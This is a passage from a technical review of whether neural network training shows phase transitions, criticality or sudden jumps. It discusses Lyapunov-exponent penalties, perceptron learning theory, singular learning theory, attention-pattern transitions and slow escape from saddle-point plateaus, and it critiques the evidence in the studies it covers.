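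In untrained networks, Vock and Meisel found that the critical connection strength falls as the network gets wider, roughly as the number of neurons to the power −0.55. A neuron that adds up N random inputs receives a total proportional to √N, so its weights have to shrink as N^(−1/2) just to keep the signal constant. Vock and Meisel describe the decline as a finite-size effect, but it differs from the sharpening that would identify a phase transition.

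### Training with a penalty

Intervening on the exponent gives stronger evidence than a correlation. Vock and Meisel added a term to the loss,

loss = error on the task + α · (λ_target − λ)²

so that gradient descent would reduce the errors and hold the Lyapunov exponent near a chosen target at the same time. They trained a small network with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) on MNIST, using four common types of starting weights. Ordinary training always produced a supercritical network. With the penalty, the exponent stayed near zero and accuracy improved for all four types. Accuracy was best with an exponent near zero and a moderate α, and stronger adjustments reduced it.

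The penalty clearly helped this network, but it is less clear that criticality is the reason. In a network with three layers of weights, the targets that Vock and Meisel tried (−0.2, 0 and 0.2) correspond to maximum magnifications of 0.55, 1 and 1.8, which are modest differences in sensitivity. A network that is too sensitive to small changes in its input may classify new images worse even if it has no phase transition.

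Vock and Meisel also trained networks on a sequence of 2,000 tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of object apart. With ordinary training, the networks gradually became worse at learning new tasks and more supercritical. The penalty prevented this about as well as an existing method that resets inactive neurons.

Another of their experiments produced a sudden loss of function. They trained an image generator on MNIST, then trained each new generation on images from the previous one, for 40 generations. Image quality declined gradually until about generation 25, when it collapsed and a classifier could identify the digits only at the chance rate of 10%. The Lyapunov exponent dropped abruptly below zero at the same time. With the penalty, the classifier still identified 94.7% of the digits after 40 generations.

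Vock and Meisel call the collapse a critical transition. But in the ten or so generations before the collapse, the exponent approached zero while the images got worse, the opposite of the pattern in the 80 photograph models. And a network that produces nearly the same image whatever its input must have a negative exponent, so the drop in the exponent may reflect the collapse rather than explain it. The penalty's success does show that keeping the generator responsive to its input prevents the collapse.

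### Power laws in the weights

A penalty imposes criticality from outside. Self-organised criticality would require training to find the critical point unaided, and Katsnelson, Vanchurin and Westerhout (2021), in *Self-organized criticality in neural networks*, claimed that it generally does. In their theory, the distance d of a weight from its equilibrium value has a probability of the form

p(d) ∝ (g·d² + c)^(−k) · exp(−h·d²)

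where g, c, k and h are constants. The first factor gives a power law at intermediate distances and the second cuts off large ones. To test this, they trained one network on MNIST for about 3,000 passes through the data and then followed a few randomly chosen weights for another 200. The changes in these weights followed a power law in the middle range and a bell curve beyond it.

This is thin evidence for a general claim, because it comes from a few weights in one network and the power laws are inferred from straight lines drawn on logarithmic axes. More fundamentally, the simplest version of the theory has one neuron and one weight and still produces the power law, so the power law does not require collective behaviour. *Dataset-Learning Duality and Emergent Criticality* likewise shows, in a toy model, that certain combinations of activation and loss function produce power-law fluctuations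 even when the training data have no critical structure.

In *Heavy-tailed update distributions arise from information-driven self-organization in nonequilibrium learning*, Zhang and Tang (2025) studied a wider range of networks, with up to a million weights, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small language task, and measured how much the weights changed at each training step. Large changes were far more common than in a bell curve, and the distribution looked like a power law with an exponent between 3 and 5, early and late in training. The pattern remained when the network trained on all the examples at every step, so the random choice of examples cannot be the only cause. Large changes also clustered in time, as earthquakes do.

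Zhang and Tang propose that training keeps weight changes as random as possible while they still carry a certain amount of information about the neurons' activity. They derive that the information in a change grows as the logarithm of its size, x. The most random distribution with a fixed average of ln x has the form exp(−α·ln x), which equals x^(−α), a power law. This argument does not involve a critical point. Zhang and Tang also accept that other heavy-tailed distributions may fit the data well. They found that good performance required a moderate learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), which an experimenter has to choose.

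### The edge of stability

Gradient descent brings the curvature of the loss to a stability boundary without anyone tuning it. Suppose the loss near a minimum is s·x²/2, where x is the displacement from the minimum and s is the curvature. Each training step multiplies x by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so x swings from side to side but shrinks. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, and the swings grow. The boundary is at s = 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

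In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported that, when networks train on all their examples at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to this boundary and then hovers around it. They called this the edge of stability. It is the closest that ordinary training comes to self-organised criticality, because feedback holds the network near a threshold without anyone tuning it to stay there. But the threshold marks where training steps become unstable, and a single direction in weight space can cause that instability, so it is a bifurcation rather than a collective transition. It also differs from the edge of chaos, because a network can be at the edge of stability while signals grow strongly from layer to layer.

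### Clusters of correlated neurons

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, looked for a transition in the correlations between neurons' activity. By "critical neurons" they mean strongly activated neurons that matter for a task, not neurons near a critical point. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST and linked any two neurons whose activity correlated above a threshold. Within about 100 training steps a giant component formed, much as in the random graph, and in small networks it later broke up. The component's size grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and the susceptibility peaked as the component formed. Liu and Wang concluded that the network had passed through a continuous phase transition.

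Their comparison of network sizes counts against this, because the transition became weaker in larger networks, whereas a phase transition should become sharper. The timing doesn't match a sudden gain either, because the loss fell quickly from the first step, with no plateau before the giant component appeared.

### A rule that reaches criticality and training that leaves it

In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) directly tested whether a network can reach the critical point by itself. They adapted Bornholdt and Rohlf's idea of changing each node's connections based on its activity.

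1. Show the network a batch of images, and measure how much each neuron's output varies from image to image.
2. Pick half of the neurons at random, and compare their variation with the average variation of the image pixels.
3. If a neuron varies less than the pixels do, strengthen 1% of its incoming connections by a small fixed amount. If it varies more, weaken them.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

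The rule uses only information available at each neuron and never measures the Lyapunov exponent. Vock and Meisel applied it to networks with nine hidden layers of 1,600 neurons. Some networks started with weights so small that signals vanished within a few layers, and others with weights so large that signals grew at every layer. After 20 passes through MNIST, all had reached a branching parameter of 1, a Lyapunov exponent of about 0 and the same average connection strength.

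The rule does bring the network to the critical point from either side, but mostly because of how its threshold is set. The rule adjusts every neuron until its activity matches that of the input, and a network in which every layer is as active as the input has a branching parameter of 1 by definition. The exponent's convergence to zero follows less directly from the rule, which makes it more interesting.

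The rule alone does not teach the network to recognize digits, so Vock and Meisel combined it with gradient descent, applying it after every training step in networks of nine hidden layers with 1,000 neurons each. They tried five strengths of the rule, from 0.00001 to 0.001 per adjustment, and also trained networks without it. Without the rule, training steadily pushed the network away from the critical point and into the supercritical range. Increasing the rule's strength kept the network closer to criticality but made it less accurate. Training without the rule gave the highest accuracy.

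Vock and Meisel attribute the apparent conflict with the 2025 result, in which moving a network towards criticality made it more accurate, to a difference between the methods. The penalty was part of the loss, so gradient descent could look for weights that were good for both the task and the exponent. The local rule ignores the task and can undo what the network has just learned. As evidence, they found that the changes made by the rule and by gradient descent pointed in largely unrelated, slightly opposed directions. The 2025 experiments had also shown that strong adjustments reduce accuracy.

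That explanation is plausible, but it gives closeness to criticality a smaller role than the earlier paper did. In the 2026 experiment, the most accurate network was furthest from the critical point. A useful control would be to raise the rule's threshold to hold the network at a supercritical value. If accuracy fell just as much, the interference would be the cause, whereas a smaller drop would mean that the network benefits from being supercritical.

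Training alone did not bring the networks in either paper to criticality. The 80 photograph models all ended up supercritical, as did the MNIST networks in both papers when they were trained without a penalty or a rule.

### A language model said to reason at criticality

*PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality* (Gokden, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim. PLDR models are language models in which extra trained layers produce tables of numbers that help determine the attention pattern. Gokden reports that in models able to reason, these tables hardly change from one input to another. The proposed order parameter is the difference between the tables in repeated runs, relative to their average size. A value near zero is supposed to indicate better reasoning, and scores on standard tests of common sense and comprehension supported this.

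Gokden trained ten models of this design, each with 110 million weights. Whether a model was "near" or "below" criticality depended on its maximum learning rate and the length of its warm-up, the initial period of training when the learning rate rises. Gokden chose both by hand, whereas self-organised criticality is supposed to arise without outside tuning. The experiment cannot show how much the results vary by chance, because no two models had the same settings, or whether the change sharpens as models grow, because all ten were the same size.

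The comparison may reflect whether training worked at all more than it reflects reasoning. According to Gokden, PLDR models trained with unsuitable settings produce random sequences of words, and almost any measure of a model's internal state might distinguish those from working models. The order parameter also can't be applied to ordinary transformers, which in effect fix the last of these tables in advance, so the difference between runs for that table would be zero whether the model was good, bad or untrained.

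## When does theory predict a jump as training data increase?

Learning can have a first-order transition without a critical point. Since the late 1980s, physicists have looked for such transitions in networks that learn from examples, usually with the number of training examples as the control parameter. They treat each possible setting of the weights as a state of a physical system, then calculate which kind of setting is most probable for a given amount of data.

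Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, assume that training is partly random, and that the probability of producing a particular network depends on the network's error and on a temperature T. If that probability is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is the number of training errors, then the most common kind of network depends on how well each kind fits and how many weight settings it has. Suppose T is 1 and one kind of network makes 10 errors, while another makes 11 but has 1,000 times as many settings. The extra error reduces the probability of each setting by a factor of 2.7, so the worse kind is still about 370 times as probable. More examples widen the gap in errors, and at some point the better kind becomes more probable.

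### A jump to perfect generalisation

The first clear case is a calculation the physicist Géza Györgyi published in 1990, after related work by Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida. It concerns the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the weighted sum of its N inputs. Györgyi also restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so there are 2^N possible perceptrons. One of them, the teacher, labels random inputs. A second perceptron, the student, has to match the teacher using only those examples.

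The order parameter is the overlap R, which is 1 if the student and teacher agree on every weight and 0 if they agree on half. The student's error rate on new inputs is

ε = arccos(R)/π

Counting the students that fit all the examples shows where the jump comes from. About exp(0.431N) students agree with the teacher on 84.5% of the weights. They get 25.8% of new inputs wrong, so each further example eliminates about a quarter of those that remain. After αN examples, the average number left is roughly

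exp(N·(0.431 − 0.298α))

This drops below one at α = 1.45, and students with either higher or lower agreement run out sooner. With 1,000 weights, 1,400 examples leave more than a million imperfect students on average, while 1,500 leave practically none. The error rate of a typical student that fits the examples therefore falls from around a quarter to zero without passing through 10% or 5%, because students that close to the teacher are so rare that the examples eliminate them earlier.

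The average count overstates how much data the student needs, because enormous numbers of students fit a few unusual training sets. More exact calculations put the jump at about 1.245 examples per weight according to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), or 1.249 according to *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017). An early rigorous proof, *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, required 2.0821 examples per weight to guarantee that almost certainly no other perceptron fits the data.

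Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, describes a version with very noisy training that makes the competing states visible. The free energy, divided by temperature, is

f(R) = a·ε(R) − S(R)

where a is the number of examples per weight divided by T, and S(R) is the logarithm of the number of students with overlap R, per weight. One valley is always at R = 1. While a is below 1.69, a lower valley lies at an imperfect overlap, where the student gets at least 30% of new inputs wrong. Above 1.69 the perfect student is favoured, but the imperfect valley survives as a metastable state until a reaches 2.08. A student stuck in it still has an error rate of about 19% just before the valley disappears. Kinzel notes that this produces hysteresis, as at other first-order transitions. In simulations, Seung et al., in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*, found that approximate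 calculations of this kind were accurate at high temperatures and right about the general pattern at low ones.

Weights in real networks vary continuously, which can remove the jump. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) found that if the training error is a smooth function of continuous weights, the error on new inputs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples. But in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz (1993) calculated a first-order drop in error for continuous weights as well as binary ones, in networks with many hidden neurons that vote on the answer. The drop occurred at a number of examples proportional to the number of weights.

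### A simple solution against a complex one

Singular learning theory, developed mainly by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, applies to models in which many weight settings compute the same function. This is normal in neural networks. The theory uses the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each weight setting given the training data and some initial assumptions, called the prior. For a group of similar settings, the free energy is the negative logarithm of the group's total probability, up to a constant. With n examples it is approximately

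F = nL + k·ln n

where L is the lowest loss in the group and k measures complexity. The group with the lowest F is the most probable.

The complexity term comes from the shape of the valley around the best setting. With n examples, most of the probability lies on settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. If the loss rises as the square of a weight's distance from its best value, 10,000 examples confine the weight to within about 0.01. That range shrinks as n^(−1/2), which contributes 1/2 to k. If the loss rises as the fourth power, the range is about 0.1 and shrinks as n^(−1/4), which contributes only 1/4. A flat valley counts as simple because it contains more good settings. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that k is less than half the number of weights when a whole curve or surface of settings is equally good.

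Suppose a network has a simple solution with L = 0.10 and k = 2, and a complex one with L = 0.09 and k = 5. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 3·ln n, at about n = 2,330.

| Examples n | F, simple | F, complex | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 124.5 | 45,000 to 1 for simple |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 218.0 | 16 to 1 for simple |
| 2,330 | 248.5 | 248.5 | even |
| 2,700 | 285.8 | 282.5 | 27 to 1 for complex |
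| 5,000 | 517.0 | 492.6 | 40 billion to 1 for complex |

The simple and complex solutions both exist throughout, each with a fixed loss, and only their probabilities change as training data increases. A network drawn from the posterior will have a loss close to 0.10 or close to 0.09, and very rarely anything between. This is why *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) classifies such a switch as a first-order transition.

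The switch is smooth, as in any finite system, and here the odds shift over several hundred examples. If both differences were ten times larger (0.1 in loss and 30 in k), as they might be in a larger network, the switch would still be centered at 2,330 examples but would take place over about a tenth of the range.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the formula on a small network that compresses six inputs into two neurons and then reconstructs them. The weights for each input form an arrow in a plane, and in good solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon leaves out one input and has L = 0.06874 and k = 7. A hexagon includes all six and has L = 0.04819 and k = 8.5.

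These values alone would put the switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also estimated the smaller terms that the formula leaves out, which moved the prediction to about 600. When they sampled networks from the posterior, hexagons overtook pentagons between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the theory works with realistic amounts of data, though in a very small network. The correction was large enough that predictions from the two main terms alone may be unreliable.

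### Learning to copy the previous token

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for a single attention layer. The network receives a sequence of random tokens, the units in which language models process text. At each position it has to output the previous token, except at the first, where it has to output the last token of the sequence. Copying the previous token is the first step of an induction head, a mechanism that language models use to continue repeated patterns.

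Lavie and colleagues calculated the probability of each attention pattern by adding up all the weight settings that produce it. Because the task treats every position alike, they could reduce the pattern to two order parameters:

- Pooling is the strength of equal attention to all positions. It shows how often each token occurs in the sequence, but not in what order.
- Copying is the strength of attention to the previous position, which is all the task requires.

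The prior favours small weights and therefore weak patterns, while the examples favour patterns that predict the right tokens. The influence of the examples grows with the number of training sequences, P. How the balance shifts depends on how the network turns its raw scores for each position into attention.

Ordinary transformers use softmax, which converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one. More copying then means less pooling, so there is only one independent order parameter. For sequences of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 5, the theory gives two valleys, one with weak copying and one with strong copying. They become equally deep near P = 300, where there is a first-order transition in which the most probable pattern jumps from one valley to the other and the loss drops abruptly.

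The shape of softmax helps explain the two valleys. Uniform attention gives each of 25 positions a share of 4%. If the previous token's score exceeds the others by 1, its share rises to 10%, and leads of 2 and 3 raise it to 24% and 46%. The penalty under the prior grows as the square of the lead, from 1 to 4 to 9, roughly in step with the added share. But the benefit at first grows faster than the added share, so the penalty for a weak copying pattern can exceed its benefit even when a stronger pattern's benefit exceeds its penalty.

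Linear attention only divides the scores by the sequence length, so attention can be zero or negative. With very few examples, both order parameters are zero. As the number increases, pooling grows continuously from zero, in a second-order transition like that of Landau's function. Lavie and colleagues calculate that this transition happens near P = 23, although they describe it as near 100 in their experiments. Copying becomes favourable around P = 322 and then gradually replaces pooling.

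This second change is a crossover. Reversing the signs of both order parameters together does not change the free energy, and the network must take one of the two signs when pooling first appears. Because pooling and copying are coupled, copying then becomes slightly nonzero too. Its later growth therefore has no sharp starting point, much as a magnet in an applied field has no sharp temperature at which magnetisation begins.

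Lavie and colleagues checked the theory by training ten networks at each of 14 values of P from 1 to 800. They first used Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, then continued with a method that adds random noise to each step, which samples networks from the posterior if it runs for long enough. Both methods gave order parameters close to the predictions and reproduced the jump with softmax. When they varied the sequence length and vocabulary size, the jump moved as predicted.

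The sampling is a weaker check than it seems, because every sampling run started from weights that Adam had already found and could have stayed in the same valley. Lavie and colleagues also excluded Adam runs that ended in a worse minimum, judging them by loss, not by agreement with the theory. With softmax, every run reached the best minimum, so they had nothing to exclude. This makes the predicted jump more convincing, but it also means that the experiment showed no metastability. A test for hysteresis would start each network from the weights learned at the next lower P, then repeat the series with P decreasing and compare where the jumps occur.

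The derivation applies to an extremely wide network, long sequences and a high level of assumed noise in the answers. The experiments represented each token with 10,000 numbers, which comes close to the required width, but their sequences were only 25 tokens long. The theory also covers only one layer with one attention pattern, trained on random tokens with the correct answer given at every position. The structure of real text might change the order of the transition, as might a second layer.

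### Attention by position or by meaning

Two attention mechanisms can also compete when both are useful. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) studied two-token sentences in which each token is a list of d random numbers. A teacher model mixes the tokens partly by a fixed rule based on position and partly by their content, which stands for meaning. A student model with a single attention layer is trained to reproduce the teacher's output. The control parameter is n/d, where n is the number of training sentences.

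The order parameters measure how closely the student's weights line up with the code for position and with the teacher's weights for content. Cui and colleagues found two minima of the training loss. At the positional minimum, the student's weights line up only with the position code, and at the semantic minimum, they line up only with the teacher's content weights. The positional minimum is lower when n/d is below a threshold, and the semantic minimum is lower when n/d is above it. The threshold rises if the teacher relies more on position, because the role of content is then harder to detect. Both minima exist on either side of the threshold, so the switch has the form of a first-order transition.

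In simulations with d = 1,000, the order parameters and losses agreed well with the theory. Cui and colleagues also trained networks with d from 10 to 500 at a fixed n/d, and the results of repeated runs clustered more tightly as d grew. A theory of the infinite limit requires this clustering, and few of the studies of learning discussed so far tested for it.

In the case that Cui and colleagues examined most closely, the student did worse below the threshold than a simpler model that can only use position. In every case they tried, attention overtook the simpler model either at the threshold or at a larger n/d. Someone who measured only the advantage over that model could therefore place the switch at too large an n/d.

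The calculation requires n and d to go to infinity together while sentences stay short. It also assumes that a particular algorithm converges, which Cui and colleagues believe but did not prove. The student is simpler than a real transformer layer, and its input tokens are statistically independent, unlike words in a sentence.

### Penalising large weights

The control parameter can also be something other than the amount of data, such as the strength of weight decay (L2 regularisation), a penalty on large weights that many training methods add to the loss. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, showed that strengthening this penalty can cause a transition, and that the order of the transition depends on the number of hidden layers.

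A simplified version of their argument gives all layers weights of the same size b. With D hidden layers and a penalty of strength γ, and with the constants chosen to give round numbers, the loss is

ℓ(b) = b^(2D+2) − 4·b^(D+1) + γ·b²

The middle term rewards the network for responding to its input, and the last is the penalty.

- With no hidden layers, the best b is 2/(1 + γ). It shrinks smoothly as the penalty grows and never reaches zero, so there is no transition.
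- With one hidden layer, the best b is √((4 − γ)/2), which is 0.71 at γ = 3 and 0.22 at γ = 3.9. It reaches zero at γ = 4 and stays there, which is a second-order transition.
- With two hidden layers, valleys at b = 0 and b = 1 are equally deep at γ = 3. As γ passes 3, the best b jumps from 1 to 0, which is a first-order transition.

At b = 0 the network gives the same output for every input, so the transition is between learning nothing and learning something. With two or more hidden layers, b = 0 remains a local minimum for any positive γ. A network that starts with tiny weights can therefore stay there even when a solution that uses the input would have a lower loss.

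Ziyin and Ueda proved the full result for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. In their simulations, the transition occurred at a penalty of about 0.45 with one hidden layer and 0.15 with two, and networks with activation functions behaved similarly. The proof holds for networks of any width. Like Landau's function, it does not require an infinite system, because it assumes the network is exactly at the lowest point of the loss. It also uses the average loss over all possible data, so it does not predict anything about the number of examples.

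### From the favoured solution to a trained network

All of these theories identify the most probable network or the one with the lowest loss. In physics terms, they describe equilibrium, the state a system reaches after enough time that its starting point no longer matters. Real training starts from particular weights and stops after a limited time, so it may never reach that network.

In the binary perceptron, 1.249 examples per weight are enough to identify the teacher, but *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* shows that a leading algorithm generalises perfectly only from about 1.493. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four algorithms that solve the problem, but claims success for them only outside the range from about 1.0 to 1.5 examples per weight. An experimenter using these methods might therefore need more data to see the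 jump than the equilibrium theory predicts.

Other networks can miss the favoured solution. Cui and colleagues found that gradient descent from random weights sometimes ended in the positional minimum, sometimes in the semantic one and sometimes in neither. To reach the semantic minimum reliably, they had to start from the teacher's weights, which a real learner would not have. Chen and colleagues never saw ordinary training turn a pentagon into a hexagon, although that was the clearest switch in the posterior. A high barrier might separate the two, or the change might be very rare.

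Chen and colleagues found that the same family of polygons accounted for the plateaus in ordinary training, and that each drop in loss came with a rise in estimated complexity. They therefore proposed that every sudden change during training has a counterpart in the posterior, but stressed that the two need not go together. *Math for AI safety* still lists as a central open question whether singular learning theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

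These theories also do not, on their own, explain when a jump happens during training. Their control parameter is the amount of data or the strength of a penalty, and both usually stay fixed while a network trains. Power and colleagues' network saw the same half of the division table throughout training. Such a theory could explain why generalising was the favoured solution for that amount of data, but it would need an account of the training process to explain why the network took so long to find it.

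## Why can steady training stall and then improve suddenly?

A network trained at fixed settings can improve abruptly because it takes a long time to leave a flat region of the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the slope, so training progresses slowly where the loss is nearly flat and speeds up where it is steeper. This explanation doesn't require competing states, a barrier between them, or a large population of parts, which makes it the main alternative to explaining plateaus as phase transitions.

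The flat region often surrounds a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, as at the top of a mountain pass. Training that starts near this point moves away slowly at first because the slope there is small.

### One feature and two weights

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) explains mathematically why training can stall and then improve suddenly in deep linear networks. These networks can compute only what a single layer can, but they learn unevenly because the weights in different layers multiply each other.

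Suppose the network has to multiply its input by s, using two weights v and w in a row. Its loss is (s − vw)²/2, and gradient descent with very small steps gives

dv/dt = w(s − vw) and dw/dt = v(s − vw)

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so when both are tiny, neither moves much. If they start equal, their product a = vw, the strength of the feature so far, follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

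where t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes to get from a₀ to a is

t = (1/2s) · ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

For s = 1, a feature that starts at 0.001 reaches half strength at about 3.5 units of time, and one that starts at 0.000001 reaches it at about 6.9. Starting a thousand times smaller therefore doubles the wait, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2 units in both cases. The feature grows throughout the wait. By t = 4.6, the one that started at 0.000001 has grown ten-thousandfold, to 0.01, while the loss has fallen by only 2%.

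The saddle point here is at v = w = 0. The loss falls if both weights move away from zero with the same sign, and rises if they take opposite signs. Saxe and colleagues note that deep linear networks of this kind have saddle points, but their only local minima are the best solutions. The sudden improvement therefore cannot come from crossing a barrier out of a worse minimum.

A dataset usually contains several features. If they do not interact, each follows its own curve with its own s, and the network learns the stronger ones first. From a start of 0.000001, a feature with s = 3 reaches half strength at 2.5 units, one with s = 1 at 6.9, and one with s = 0.5 at 13.1, so the total loss falls in three steps with plateaus between them. Theorists call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because the network passes near one saddle point after another as it becomes more complex. *Learning Neural Networks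 by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that this has been proved for linear networks and some two-layer ones, but not for the whole training run of deeper networks.

### More layers, longer waits

A third layer lengthens the wait dramatically. With three equal weights in a row, each weight w follows

dw/dt = w²(s − w³)

For s = 1, weights that start at 0.01 take about 99 units to bring the feature to half strength, and weights that start at 0.001 take about 999. The rise still lasts only about 2 units. With two layers, the same starting weights take 4.6 and 6.9 units.

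Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that similar rules hold for networks with smooth activation functions, which are nearly linear when signals are small. If r layers start with weights of size ε and the rest start at ordinary size, the time to leave the first saddle is constant for r = 1, grows as ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows as ε^(−(r−2)) for r = 3 or more. They tested r from 1 to 6, fitting one constant for each r at a single starting size, and the formula predicted the escape times at the other sizes well. The network's width changes only this constant. They conclude that the escape is in effect one-dimensional, with a single signal growing however many weights take part.

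Their theory applies only when the right answer correlates at least somewhat with the individual inputs. Some tasks have no such correlation, and plateaus on those tasks are especially long.

### Progress that accuracy does not show

A standard example is sparse parity. The input is a string of random bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the same few bits every time. A learner that has found two of three relevant bits still gets only half its answers right, so accuracy doesn't show that it is getting closer. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tests the obvious explanation, that training searches at random until it happens on the right combination.

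The experiments count against the idea that training is a random search. A random search would sometimes succeed right away, but in a million trials no network solved the problem much sooner than usual. Networks that began with the same weights but saw different examples took about the same time to solve it. Widening a network should speed up a random search by testing more combinations in parallel, but the gains diminished as the networks grew wider.

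Something inside the network improves instead. Consider a single neuron that outputs the sum of 51 bits, each +1 or −1, if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and the label is the product of the first two bits. Gradient descent pushes each weight by the average, over all inputs, of the label times that weight's bit, with inputs whose sum is not positive counted as zero. For the first bit, this product equals the second bit, because the first bit times itself is 1. For an irrelevant bit, it is a product of three different bits. When the sum is positive, each single bit is more likely to be positive, but a product of three bits is almost equally likely to be positive or negative. The average push is therefore 0.056 on each relevant weight and −0.0011 on each irrelevant one.

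One neuron cannot compute parity, but in a larger network these small differences accumulate. Barak and colleagues measured the largest change in any weight since training began. This change grew steadily while accuracy stayed at chance, and it distinguished real learning from training on random labels.

They also proved that a plateau occurs even without randomness in training. In a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, the relevant weights follow dw/dt = w^(k−1). For k = 3, the growth rate is w², the same as early growth in the three-layer linear network. As the number of bits increases, the network spends nearly all of its training time with an error rate of at least 49%.

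Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, measured hidden progress differently, by freezing the hidden neurons of a two-layer network at various points in training and calculating the best possible output weights for them. In one task, the error after this refitting fell from 0.829 to 0.455 in the first 200 steps, averaged over 50 starts, while the network's own loss stayed near 1. The hidden neurons already carried useful information that the output did not yet use. Kumar's proof covers a narrower set of tasks than the experiments and assumes that every training step uses the exact average over all possible inputs.

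### Plateaus in transformers

In transformers, attention is often the slow part to train. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers, copy the first, then output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every training step used new examples, so the network could not improve by memorising.

During the plateau, the network learned to copy the first number but tended to repeat one answer in the remaining positions. Its internal activity was almost identical across those positions. Meanwhile, the share of attention on the correct positions rose gradually, including between steps 50 and 150, when the loss hardly moved.

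Gopalani and Hu then tested whether attention caused the delay. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they gave a new network the attention weights and input representations of a trained one, the plateau almost disappeared. The plateau remained when they supplied only the trained input and output representations, or only the trained layers that process each position separately. These results are good causal evidence that attention was the bottleneck, but they do not explain why attention was slow to learn.

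*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation using a simpler task, in which only the last of T tokens matters. Attention starts out uniform, so with 512 tokens the relevant one gets only 0.2% of it, and the weights that process that token receive only a weak training signal. Training doesn't push attention towards the token until those weights have learned something. Each helps the other learn, so both improve slowly at first and then quickly, much like v and w in the linear network. In simulations of this model, the plateau lengthened almost in proportion to T and to the square root of the number of values representing each token. Full transformers also had longer plateaus with longer inputs, but the exponents relating plateau length to input length were different.

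*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar landscape in a model reduced to two parameters, with a flat region at the starting point followed by a sharp cliff and another flat region.

When a task requires several attention patterns, a transformer may learn them one at a time. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained networks to predict a token from three groups of four earlier positions, each group more influential than the next. The networks had three attention heads, units that each compute an attention pattern. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

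Smaller starting weights slowed these stages, as the saddle-escape explanation predicts. When the heads started exactly equal, the network learned only the first pattern, because every head received the same corrections. A tiny difference between the heads is enough for them to start separating.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to produce 16 output bits, each the parity of three input bits. The loss fell in jumps. In the jump they examined closely, two attention heads together learned which input bits determined one output bit. When they biased attention towards the correct positions, the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. They report a similar attention bottleneck in pretrained language models.

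### Shortening the wait without giving away the answer

Biasing attention works only if the experimenter already knows the right pattern. Larger starting weights are a more general remedy. Saxe and colleagues first trained a linear network to reproduce its inputs, which strengthened the features before the main task began. They found that the network then learned to classify handwritten digits faster, even counting the time spent on the first stage.

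Repeating tokens in the training data can also shorten the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues showed that repeating the relevant token B times within an input shortens it by a factor of about B in their model. Using the same relevant token in many different inputs helps too, but it slows later learning, and full transformers may overfit to the repeated token.

Training on more tasks at once can shorten a plateau. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to infer a rule from examples in the input. A network trained only on linear regression took about 35,600 steps to leave the plateau. One trained on six tasks at once took 1,900 steps and saw fewer than a hundredth as many regression examples. Networks could not learn one version of sparse parity by itself in a million steps, but they learned it in 2,300 when they trained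 on other tasks too. Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to structure that the tasks share, but the plateau for a task based on randomly generated grammars did not get shorter.

### Telling slow escape from barrier crossing

A plateau could still be a metastable state, which some researchers propose as an explanation of grokking. The two accounts predict different waits:

| Change or measurement | Slow escape from a saddle | Crossing a barrier |
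|---|---|---|
| More random noise | Usually a modest effect | Much shorter wait |
| Smaller starting weights | Longer wait | Little effect once the network has settled in the valley |
| Repeated runs | Times cluster around a typical value | Times vary widely, and some are very short |
| Larger system | Constant or gradual increase | Exponential increase, if the barrier grows with the system |
| Setting raised and lowered slowly | No lasting hysteresis | Hysteresis |

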